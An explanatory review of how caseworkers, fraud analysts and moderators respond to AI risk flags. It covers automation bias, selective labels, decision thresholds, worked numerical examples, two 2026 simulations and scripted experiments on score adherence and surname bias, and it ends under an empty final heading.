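# How human reviewers respond to AI flags in benefits, fraud and content moderation decisions

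## What an AI flag is and what its reviewer decides

An AI flag is a mark that software puts on a person, claim, transaction or post to show that it needs attention or probably breaks a rule. Welfare agencies use flags to look for fraudulent claims, banks and online shops use them to stop payments with stolen cards, and platforms use them to find posts that break their rules. Most flags are based on a risk score, a number that ranks cases by the predicted chance of some outcome. The organisation sets a threshold, and the software flags the cases that score above it.

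In many of these systems, a caseworker, fraud analyst, investigator or content moderator then reviews the flagged case and confirms or rejects the flag. A decision that goes against the flag or score is an override. Organisations tend to present the reviewer as protection against the software's mistakes. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) of its fraud software, describes human review as "the ultimate safeguard". Whether it is a safeguard depends on when reviewers follow or override a flag, whether they weigh what the decision does to the person, and whether they decide better than colleagues who work without the software.

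### Three workflows

A woman claims Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, and asks for an advance because her first payment is still weeks away. A model that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) trained on past cases uses her claim data to estimate the probability of fraud in real time. If the score is above a threshold, the request goes to an employee, as Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* describes. According to DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the employee reads all the relevant information but does not see the score or know that a model sent the case. DWP also mixes in a random sample of low-scoring requests.

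The employee approves or declines the advance. DWP does not report how long an employee spends on a case, but it does report how long claimants wait. The median is one day for requests that the model flagged and an employee then approved, compared with same-day payment for requests that no fraud control stopped. If the employee declines, the claimant can appeal or ask again, and the underlying claim goes ahead separately. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, and *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, puts the number of requests that the model scores at almost a million a year.

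Card payments are reviewed faster, and the analyst usually sees the score. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the process at a large online retailer. A model scores each order from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves orders scoring under 500 (82.1% of orders) and declines those above 617 (3.2%). Most orders in between go to an analyst, who sees the billing and shipping addresses, the goods, the device, the location of the internet connection and the card's history. The analyst can approve the order, reject it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer. In the researchers' experiment, three professional analysts took an average of 79 seconds per order without the score and 51 seconds with it. A customer whose order is rejected may pay another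 way or shop elsewhere.

Under British rules in force since 30 October 2024, a bank that suspects fraud may hold a payment for up to 72 hours past the usual deadline, the end of the next business day, according to DLA Piper's *Payment execution time limits* (2024). The bank must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and any information it needs, as EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* explains. The legal limit gives little indication of how long a reviewer actually spends on a case. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, assumes a median of six minutes per case because its developers had no public source for the figure. Insurance claims take longer because an alert typically sends the file to an investigator, who can ask for receipts or an interview before the insurer pays.

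On a platform, the software is typically a classifier, a program trained on posts that people have already judged. It estimates the probability that a new post breaks a particular rule, such as a ban on hate speech. Platforms commonly remove the posts with the highest scores automatically and send less certain ones to a review queue, along with posts that users have reported. A moderator sees the post, the rule in question and some context, perhaps the thread or the account's history, and may have only seconds to judge a short text. The moderator can leave the post up, remove it or limit its reach. The author may also receive a strike, and enough strikes can lead the platform to close the account.

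Some operators use human reviewers for only a few cases. The system in *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) looks for compromised business accounts and makes enforcement decisions automatically. It reserves human review for a subset of managed accounts, where a wrong decision would do the most damage to a real business.

### Selecting a case and sanctioning a person

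Each workflow involves deciding whether to investigate a case and whether to stop money, demand repayment, remove a post or close an account. These two decisions are easy to confuse, but they require different amounts of evidence. A one-in-five chance of fraud may well justify ten minutes of an employee's time, but it is a poor reason to refuse someone an advance, because four out of five people refused would be honest.

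The reviewer's decision can also require different evidence from the flag. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) defines welfare fraud as an intentional misrepresentation or omission to obtain benefits for which a person is not eligible. Software can detect that two records of someone's earnings differ, but the difference doesn't show whether the claimant lied, misread the form or had an employer who reported late. Someone has to find that out before a penalty is imposed, which nobody did in Michigan's unemployment insurance scandal.

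Being selected for review can still harm a claimant, though, even when the reviewer gets the answer right. In DWP's figures for 2024–25, the model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but employees declined the older group's referred requests at only 0.58 times the rate. Employees therefore cleared a larger share of the older group's flags, but only after the requests had been delayed by a day. In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) argues that whether a welfare system supports people or controls them depends more on who bears the burden of its errors than on the type of model. When Los Angeles County uses predictions to offer help to people at risk of homelessness, the state bears the burden of a wrong prediction, whereas the recipient bears the burden of a wrong fraud accusation.

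Reviewers also differ in how much of either decision they make. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) distinguishes people who receive a finished output and keep or change it, people who use the output as one tool in making their own decision, and people who only supply information while the software decides. An agency can say it has "a human in the loop" in all three situations.

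### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and selective adherence

Automation bias means following a machine's output despite evidence against it, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A caseworker makes the first error if she stops a benefit because software matched the claimant to a payroll record with someone else's date of birth. A fraud analyst makes the second if he approves an order with an obviously invented address because no alert appeared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both errors from settings such as aviation and monitoring. Only reviewers who see unflagged cases can make the second error. Where staff see only flagged cases, the model and its threshold determine which problems are missed, and reviewers cannot catch them.

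Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which a reviewer gives a machine's output less weight than its accuracy deserves. An analyst who once saw the software block a loyal customer might start approving nearly every flagged order, including those placed with stolen cards. *Computer Says No* (2021) traces the term to work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on people who avoid algorithms even when using them would help.

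Selective adherence means following an AI's output more readily when it matches what the reviewer already believes, such as a stereotype. A caseworker who thinks immigrants cheat may immediately confirm a flag on someone with a foreign name, but look for an innocent explanation when the same flag appears on someone with a local name. Her overall override rate could look normal despite this bias.

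These labels are hard to apply because a person who follows a wrong flag might have made the same mistake without it, if the case looked bad. To attribute the mistake to the software, a researcher has to know what similar people decide without the flag. Researchers often score single answers, however. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the American public, counting following incorrect advice as automation bias and rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion. On that scoring, the public showed automation bias in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and aversion was the more common error in both groups.

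### What to compare the reviewer with

One comparison is between reviewers who see the software's output and unassisted judgement, the decisions similar reviewers make on similar cases without it. This shows whether the software helps the people who use it. A second comparison is between reviewers with the software and the software alone, which shows whether the human step adds accuracy. If the reviewer and the software together decide better than either does alone, researchers call this complementarity or synergy, the term *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) uses.

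On average, the two comparisons give opposite results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results where the experiment had also measured the AI alone, the person and AI together did worse, by 0.35, than whichever of the two did better alone. The review covers generative AI and excludes simple predictive models, which produce many fraud scores, so it is indirect evidence about AI flags. Their 2024 review of mostly older systems found the same pattern, with a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.23 against the better of the two. A fraud team could therefore truthfully report that software had improved its analysts' work even if the software alone would have made fewer mistakes. The team might still have reason to keep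 the analysts, who can also hear an explanation or notice a hardship that the score leaves out.

Both comparisons show only that decisions differ until someone checks those decisions against the truth. In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent. The base rate, the share of all cases, flagged or not, that are fraudulent, mistaken or rule-breaking, is 2%. Software flags 500 claims, and 100 of them are fraudulent. The other 400 are false positives, flags on people who have done nothing wrong. The precision of the flags, the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly, is 20%. Precision can also be calculated for the cases a reviewer confirms. These figures are easy to work out here because we know which of the invented claims are fraudulent.

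### Cases with no recorded outcome

In the example, 100 of the 9,500 claims that the software passed are fraudulent. A real agency would not know this, and if nobody investigates those 100 claims, its files will show them as honest. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases get a recorded outcome. Medicine has long had a version of it, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes as verification bias, where only the patients whom a doctor selects for the definitive test get a definitive diagnosis.

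The gap also affects what the software learns. The agency wants to know the chance of fraud given the information in a file. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on recorded outcomes estimates that chance only for the sort of case that someone chose to investigate. The two probabilities can differ greatly if investigators acted on something not in the file, such as a hesitant answer on the telephone. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that such unrecorded knowledge complicates any comparison of an algorithm with human decisions.

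Which outcomes remain unknown depends on the workflow. If a shop approves a fraudulent card payment, it will probably find out later, when the cardholder disputes the charge. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) puts the delay at anywhere from seconds to weeks after an alert. If the shop blocks the payment, it may never learn whether the customer was honest. In benefits, by contrast, paying a claim reveals nothing unless somebody checks it. With posts, often no later event settles whether a joke was hateful, and the recorded "truth" is another person's judgement.

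DWP reports that its model is 2.9 times as effective as a random sample at finding fraudulent advances, but it counts a referral as correct when an employee declined payment. The employees do not see the model's score, so the score itself cannot influence their decisions. But if the same innocent details raise the score and lead employees to decline payment, the measure will count wrong referrals as correct. The random sample of low-scoring requests helps because it provides outcomes for some unflagged cases, though it yields little evidence when fraud is rare. In the invented example, a check of 475 unflagged claims would find about five fraudulent ones.

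Randomly choosing the cases in which reviewers see a score makes it possible to compare their errors with and without it, even though nobody learns the truth about blocked cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) develops this method for bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received a computed risk assessment in a random subset of cases. If the judge demands cash bail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done on unconditional release. The same method can be applied to payments. Suppose a company splits its orders at random into two large groups of equal size, and analysts see a fraud score in only one. Each group should contain about the same number of honest orders, H, which nobody knows. If analysts with the score approve 850 honest orders and those without it approve 830, they have wrongly blocked H −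 850 and H − 830, a difference of about 20 whatever H is. The company can therefore learn which group makes fewer errors, but not how many errors either makes, provided that the truth about approved orders comes out later and that the score affects customers only through the analyst's decision. In Dane County, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, and following them automatically would have led to worse decisions than the judge's.

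### Why child protection screening counts as evidence

Some of the best field evidence on officials who see risk scores comes from child protection rather than benefits. Someone calls a hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect, software scores the family from administrative records, and a call worker who sees the score decides whether to send an investigator. The best-known system is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which Dedyaev includes among his six welfare cases. As in benefits work, the public employees have heavy caseloads, the families are often poor, the score is built from government data, and there is a record of what the worker did with it.

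The call worker is making a selection decision, however. Taking a child from home is a later step with its own legal process, so a worker who follows a high score has only opened an inquiry. The score also predicts future events, such as a child's placement in foster care, whereas a fraud reviewer has to establish whether a claimant has already misstated something. Call workers also have more reason to fear a mistaken override, which may leave a child in danger, while a benefits reviewer who overrides a fraud flag usually risks some public money. Call workers might therefore follow high scores more readily than benefits staff would follow fraud flags, and their override rates do not transfer directly to benefits decisions.

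## What calculation and simulation predict about review

Suppose again that an agency receives 10,000 claims and that 2% of them, or 200, are fraudulent. This time its software is better and flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones, so it flags 160 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones. Its precision is only about 25% because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1. Real systems can have similar precision. Hatipoğlu's *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles* cites official figures on a DWP algorithm that flagged about 200,000 housing benefit claims. Two-thirds of the claims it referred as high-risk were legitimate.

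### Three reviewers of the same 650 flags

An automatic reviewer confirms every flag. An independent reviewer judges each file on its merits, recognising 80% of the fraudulent claims and 85% of the honest ones. A hurried reviewer has the same skill but reads only 30% of the files and confirms the flags on the rest without reading them.

| Reviewer | Fraudulent claims confirmed | Honest claims confirmed | Precision |
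|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| Independent | 128 | about 74 | 64% |
| Hurried | about 150 | about 365 | 29% |

The independent reviewer lets go 32 fraudulent claims that the software had caught, but she also clears about 416 honest people. The hurried reviewer confirms the flags on 112 fraudulent and 343 honest claims without reading them. From the files he studies, he confirms about 38 more fraudulent claims and 22 more honest ones. He does 30% of the reading but gets only about an eighth of the independent reviewer's improvement in precision, because most of the flags he confirms are on honest claims he never opened.

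If the independent reviewer had no software and read all 10,000 claims with the same skill, she would confirm 160 fraudulent claims as fraud, but also 1,470 honest ones, a precision of about 10%. The software helps her a great deal, mainly by removing most of the honest claims before she starts. Compared with the software alone, she wrongly confirms far fewer people but also catches less fraud, so whether she improves on it depends on how bad each error is.

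She also overrides about 69% of the flags, compared with 21% for the hurried reviewer. A reviewer who never made a mistake would override 75%, so the 69% is not in itself a sign that she distrusts the software, though a manager might take it as one. Measured override rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the precision of the flags.

### When the reviewer sees only the software's data

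The 64% figure assumes that the independent reviewer is equally good at recognising honest claims whether or not the software has wrongly flagged them. That is plausible if she can phone an employer or ask the claimant for a payslip, but much less so if she sees only the data that the software used. For example, if an employer's late report has made two records of a claimant's earnings disagree, she sees the same mismatch that the software flagged.

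A simple model of this uses s for the share of flagged claims on which the shared data lead the reviewer to the software's conclusion, and assumes she judges the rest independently. She then confirms 128 + 32s fraudulent claims and 73.5 + 416.5s honest ones. Precision falls from 64% when s is 0 to 53% when s is 10%, 43% when it is 25%, and 34% when it is 50%. When s is 100%, she confirms every flag, as the automatic reviewer does, however carefully she reads.

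At 70%, her results are identical to the hurried reviewer's, so an agency could not tell from its totals whether its staff were skipping files or reading every one and finding nothing new. More time per case would help staff who skip files but not those who already read them all, who need different information.

### How sure a reviewer should be before imposing a sanction

Let p be the probability that a claimant is guilty, C_w the cost of a wrongful sanction and C_m the cost of a miss, meaning a guilty person who goes unsanctioned. If the reviewer imposes the sanction, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_w, because the sanction does harm only if the person is innocent. If she does not, the expected cost is p × C_m. Sanctioning is the better choice when (1 − p) × C_w is smaller than p × C_m, which rearranges to

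p > C_w / (C_w + C_m).

If a wrongful sanction is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%. The formula leaves out any cost of correct decisions. It also can't supply the four-to-one ratio, which is a judgement about the harm of taking rent money from an innocent family. Ugarov et al. (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, note that the best threshold for a warning system depends on how the user weighs the two errors, and that current guidance only assumes people weigh them equally.

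Even the independent reviewer's confirmations fall short of the 80% threshold on average. If a miss counts as one unit of harm, sanctioning everyone she confirms would cause about 294 units through wrongful sanctions, while sanctioning none of them would cause 128 through missed fraud. Some of her confirmed cases may be much stronger than others, and she could sanction those. The rest need more evidence. If an equally skilled colleague rechecked all the confirmed cases using fresh information, such as an interview, about 102 fraudulent and 11 honest claims would remain, a precision of 90%.

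Odds make it easier to see how much more evidence is needed to reach an 80% threshold. The odds that a claim is fraudulent start at 1 to 49. The software flags 80% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 16, to about 1 to 3. The independent reviewer's confirmation multiplies them by a further 5.3 (80% divided by 15%), to about 1.7 to 1. The threshold is odds of 4 to 1, so her confirmation would have to multiply the odds after the flag by about 12 instead of 5.3.

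The same reasoning gives a much lower threshold for opening a case. If a check costs a twentieth as much as a missed fraud and reliably finds the fraud, it is worth doing whenever the probability of fraud is above 5%. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a similar "fail-safe approach" in safety-related workplaces, where designers set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing critical events and accept that most alarms will be false. Such a low threshold causes harm when the reviewer also uses it to decide whether to impose a sanction.

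A reviewer who thinks about her own position weighs the blame she expects for each kind of mistake instead of the harm to society. Suppose the agency learns of every miss but discovers only one wrongful sanction in twenty, and blames her four times as much for a wrongful sanction it discovers as for a miss. If blame for a miss counts as 1, her expected blame for a wrongful sanction is 4 × 0.05, or 0.2. She then does best for herself by sanctioning whenever the probability of a violation exceeds 0.2/1.2, about 17%. The average flag, at 25%, exceeds that threshold. If the agency blames her only for misses, the threshold drops to zero, and she has no selfish reason to open the file.

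Reviewers learn about different mistakes in different workflows. Card-payment analysts are more likely to hear about the frauds they approved than about the honest customers they blocked, so their threshold for blocking payments should drift down. In benefits, appeals expose wrongful sanctions, but missed frauds are seldom discovered. Staff might become too cautious about sanctioning, unless claimants rarely appeal or managers count only the fraud that the team finds.

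Some experimental evidence suggests that one-sided feedback moves people's thresholds. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a mammography task in which the experimenters exaggerated how many cancers participants had missed. The participants became too ready to report cancer. They received feedback rather than blame, and no one's job was at stake, but the shift is in the direction the formula predicts.

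### Rare targets and frequent false alarms

The threshold rule describes what a reviewer should do given the downsides she faces. Psychologists have found two ways the mix of cases itself changes what people do.

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that participants demanded more evidence before saying a target was present when targets were rare, a large shift of 1.80 standard deviations towards answering "absent". They found no reliable change in participants' ability to tell a target from a distractor.

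Part of that shift is sensible. With an 80% threshold and a queue in which half the cases are fraudulent, the evidence in the file only has to multiply the odds of fraud by 4. In a queue with 2% fraud, it has to multiply them by 196. A reviewer who asks for more evidence when fraud is rare is following the formula, and she will miss more fraud as a result. Raising the standard becomes a problem when misses do great harm, as in airport screening. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible to the effect, and that it is hard to reduce. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most of the misses to wandering attention, which would make a higher standard the lesser cause.

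How this effect would influence a flag reviewer depends on what is rare in the queue. If few flagged claims are fraudulent, it pushes the reviewer towards dismissing flags. If a platform's classifier is right about 97% of the posts it sends to moderators, wrongly flagged posts are rare, and a moderator who has confirmed thirty flags in a row may well confirm a wrong one too. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises an automation experiment with a similar result, in which people noticed fewer of the automation's failures when it was more reliable. Even when it was unreliable, they noticed fewer than people doing the task by hand.

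The evidence comes from visual search, though, and reading a benefits file is a different task. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of images, so a queue with 25% fraud falls in a range that researchers have hardly studied. Smaller studies reported larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. The shift was also considerably larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, which benefits reviewers seldom do. In some classification tasks without feedback, the effect reversed, and people widened the category to include milder examples as clear ones became rarer. A fraud reviewer who sees little real fraud might therefore begin to treat ordinary paperwork errors as suspicious and become more likely to confirm flags.

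People respond to fewer alarms when false alarms are frequent, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had 138 undergraduates work on a demanding task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the participants responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true. This matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. When 75% of alarms are true, a person who responds to a random 75% of them acts correctly 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for a person who responds to all of them.

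Field data from medicine fit this pattern in part. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed almost 1.3 million on-screen reminders sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeated reminders. The number of patients and visits made no difference, and clinicians did not gradually stop responding to newly introduced reminders. They were apparently reacting more to how many reminders came at once and how little new information these contained than to general tiredness. But the study did not check which reminders should have been accepted, and *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance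 Capacity* points out that an override may reflect a duplicate message or a justified clinical decision.

The number of false alarms does not always affect compliance. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving simulator studies in which people complied with collision warnings at similar rates despite different numbers of false alarms.

On this evidence, frequent false flags should push reviewers towards dismissing. The evidence may apply less directly to a review queue, because a person who ignores an alarm can carry on with other work, whereas a reviewer usually has to record a decision on each case. False flags may instead reduce the effort a reviewer puts in, and the result then depends on which decision takes less effort. The hurried reviewer in the example confirms whatever he does not read. A reviewer who studied a random quarter of the files and dismissed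 the rest unread would confirm only 32 fraudulent claims and about 18 honest ones. She would have the independent reviewer's precision but miss 128 of the 160 flagged frauds. If confirming takes one click and dismissing takes a written justification, frequent false flags could plausibly produce more wrongful sanctions.

### Two simulations from 2026

Researchers have also simulated whole review systems, using more realistic cases than the 10,000 invented claims. Two of these simulations, both from 2026, deal with welfare. Neither involved observing human reviewers, so their results depend on the researchers' assumptions or on how a language model behaves in a reviewer's place.

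*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) examines the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income American households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors amount to 6% or more of benefits will have to pay part of the benefit costs. The errors include underpayments as well as overpayments, and many are the agency's own mistakes, so a flag here is not an accusation of fraud. The paper compares ways of choosing which cases an experienced employee should check before the state pays. One ranks cases by risk score, and the employee then searches parts of each file for errors. In another, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that does not match the payslip. In a combined approach, the employee checks the AI flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then searches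 the cases without flags.

The cases and their errors come from federal quality-control records for 2024. The behaviour of the AI and the reviewers is assumed:

- The AI flags 80% of the errors that leave a trace in the file, and 80% of its flags are correct.
- Checking a flag takes 5 minutes, and the reviewer corrects a real error 80% of the time.
- Searching one part of a file, such as earned income, without a flag takes 10 minutes and succeeds 50% of the time.

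Of the 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) that start at or above 6%, the combined approach brings 26 below it, risk scores alone 25 and AI flags alone 19. Where both the combined approach and risk scores alone succeed, risk scores alone typically take about seven times as much reviewer time as the combined approach. AI flags alone sometimes fail because they cannot reveal a job that the applicant never mentioned. In Massachusetts, the detectable errors run out before the state reaches the target, while California reaches it quickly. The combined approach eases this shared-data problem by having people search the unflagged cases.

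The factor of seven comes largely from the assumed times and success rates. Under these assumptions, a reviewer spends about 8 minutes checking flags for each error corrected, while an ordinary search would take at least 20 minutes per correction even if every part searched contained an error. If ordinary searches succeeded 80% of the time, the factor would fall to 2.8. The assumed search time of 10 minutes also looks slow compared with the state case study that Chohlas-Wood cites, in which experienced caseworkers checked both earned and unearned income in under 5 minutes. Halving the search time reduces the factor to 3.5. The combined approach still costs less in most places under every variation he tried, but he did not vary the precision of the flags separately. At the 25% precision of the fraud example, a reviewer would spend about 25 minutes checking flags for each correction.

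The simulated reviewers also don't have the problems described above. A false flag takes them five minutes and never leads them to change a correct payment, and their success rate stays the same however many false flags they see. But the procedure has them check only the flag in a flagged case, so they miss any other errors. This is one reason the combined approach fails in the District of Columbia. Letting reviewers also search the unflagged parts of flagged cases, and work strictly in order of risk, brings all 27 below 6%, but usually at a higher cost.

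*A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* (2026) simulates welfare eligibility decisions made by reviewers who change their behaviour in response to the software. Four open-source language models played the reviewers, and equations tracked how their attention and trust in the algorithm changed. Across 16,070 decisions, the reviewers saw the algorithm's recommendation either before or after forming a provisional assessment. When the recommendation came first, all four models corrected a smaller share of the errors in routine cases, by between 16.7 and 43.1 percentage points.

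In the fraud example, if the independent reviewer recognised 16.7 percentage points fewer of the wrongly flagged claims, she would confirm the flags on about 155 honest people instead of 74. With a drop of 43.1 points, she would confirm about 285. In the simulation, an algorithm that was more accurate on routine cases also made reviewers more dependent on it in unusual ones, but only when they saw its recommendation first. The resulting shifts in attention did not reliably improve decisions about applicants with missing documents or income from gig work.

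The researchers describe these results as directional evidence, not estimates of human behaviour. This caution is warranted because they themselves wrote the equations for attention and trust, and a language model may follow a recommendation in its prompt for different reasons than a tired caseworker would. But all four models moved in the same direction, and the prediction is easy to test on people by randomly varying when they see the recommendation.

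## Scripted experiments with officials and members of the public

In a scripted experiment, researchers invent the cases and choose the advice, so they can make the advice conflict with other evidence and count how many people follow it. They can also vary one detail at random, such as where a score came from. Participants often reject the advice, though it can still influence their decisions.

### A score that contradicts the file

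Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, asked people in the Netherlands to act as members of a school board. Three teachers had finished a trial year, and the board could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told a random half that an algorithm had produced the score and the other half that consultants had. Everyone read that the score was 95% accurate.

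The teachers' scores were 4, 6 and 8. In every case, the teacher with the 4 had a positive or mixed evaluation, while one of her colleagues had a negative one. The researchers had in mind Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithmic score despite a good record.

Members of the public took part in the first two experiments. They were plausible decision-makers because Dutch school boards include volunteers such as parents. The participants in the third experiment were civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other bodies. The table shows how many participants followed the score and dismissed the teacher who scored 4.

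| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 members of the public, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

In every group, between 77% and 89% of participants dismissed the teacher with the negative evaluation instead. The source of the score made no detectable difference to members of the public, although an effect smaller than about five percentage points could have gone undetected even with the two samples combined. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than the consultants.

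Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report finding no automation bias, but they tested only whether people would follow a score more often if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert. This is narrower than testing whether people follow wrong advice. If 60% of participants in both groups had followed the score, the researchers would also have found no difference, even though most participants would have gone against the written evaluation. None of the three experiments had a group that saw no score, so they cannot show how many mistakes the score caused.

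Even the low percentages in the table may overstate how many people followed the score. Between 6% and 11% of participants dismissed the remaining teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation, so some people were probably choosing carelessly or for reasons of their own.

However, participants had no way to check whether the score was wrong, and someone who believed the 95% figure had a reasonable case for following it. The contradiction was also hard to miss because a small table showed the score and the evaluation side by side, whereas a benefits reviewer might have to find the contradicting payslip in a long file or ask the claimant for it. The results show that people use contrary evidence when someone gives it to them, in a single decision with a system they have never used before. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think deference could grow as officials gain experience with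 systems that perform well.

### The effect of a Moroccan surname

In the second and third experiments, the researchers also varied the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. Half the participants saw a typical Dutch name and half saw "El Amrani", a common name among Dutch citizens of Moroccan background. Selective adherence would mean dismissing her more often when she was called El Amrani. The analysis covered only participants of Dutch descent. The figures are again the shares who followed the score.

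| Participants and source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Public, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Public, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

With both sources combined, members of the public dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name 12.3% of the time and the teacher with the Dutch name 8.6% of the time. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat this as evidence of selective adherence, but the evidence is fairly weak. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042, compared with 0.083 on a two-sided test). They had predicted the direction in advance, which is a fair reason to use a one-sided test, but the difference was no longer significant once they excluded people who had misread the task.

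Most of the difference also came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. The surname made a difference of 6.7 points in that group and 1.0 point in the algorithm group. Chance could explain the contrast between the groups (p = 0.147), so the experiment doesn't show that algorithms reduce the bias. But it offers little direct evidence that people follow algorithms selectively, although others often cite it as evidence of this.

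Civil servants showed the reverse effect, dismissing the teacher with the Moroccan name less often. They answered the survey weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of families, many of foreign descent, of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider three explanations. Civil servants' training might make them better than the public at setting prejudice aside. They might have wanted to look unprejudiced, especially as the invitation came from a panel with links to the government. Or the scandal might have made them more alert to discrimination, which is the explanation the researchers prefer.

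Some evidence supports this. When asked for an example of a public body using algorithms, a third of the participants named the scandal. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that was no longer significant.

The design cannot confirm the explanation because nobody ran the experiment on civil servants before the scandal. The second and third experiments differed in the participants' occupation, the date and the survey panel. The third also had no attention check, and it always gave the best evaluation to the teacher with the lowest score. Any of these differences could have contributed to the reversal. The comparison by familiarity doesn't confirm the explanation either. People who had heard of government algorithms may differ from other civil servants in many ways, and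 a smaller group makes any difference less likely to reach significance. The comparison also concerns the source of the score, not the surname. A sincere change of attitude and a wish to look unprejudiced would produce the same answers in an anonymous survey about an invented teacher.

American experiments have found selective adherence more directly. As Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recount, Green and Chen (2019) gave members of the public details of arrests and asked them to predict whether each defendant would reoffend. Participants followed the algorithm more closely when it predicted high risk for a black defendant or low risk for a white one. In a similar experiment, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that the algorithm's predictions did not significantly change participants' decisions, even when they received feedback about its high accuracy or were paid for correct answers.

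### Whether a score changes the weight of risk

An official who uses a score has to predict reoffending and also decide how much risk justifies acting. Under the threshold rule given earlier, that decision depends on how bad a wrongful sanction is compared with a miss. A score can improve her estimate of the probability of guilt, but it could also change her threshold if a risk figure at the top of the screen makes her worry more about misses. Suppose she regards a wrongful sanction as four times as bad as a miss, so her threshold is 80%. If seeing scores leads her to count each miss twice as heavily, a wrongful sanction becomes twice as bad as a miss, and her threshold falls to 67%. She will then sanction some people she would previously have let go on the same evidence.

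Green and Chen tested for such a shift in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Distort Human Decision-Making in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021). They had 2,140 members of the public make simulated decisions about either releasing defendants before trial or granting government loans. Seeing a risk assessment changed how participants weighed risk, which counteracted the potential benefit of more accurate predictions. In the pretrial task, participants reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, they became more cautious about risk in general, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%.

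The loan task is the closer of the two to benefits work, because the person who loses out is someone the programme is meant to help. An agency that checked only whether its staff predicted fraud more accurately with a score would miss this kind of harm. But the participants had no caseload, no training in the programme's purpose and no claimant in front of them, and any of these could make real officials more or less prone to the shift.

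### Discriminatory advice for recruiters and bankers

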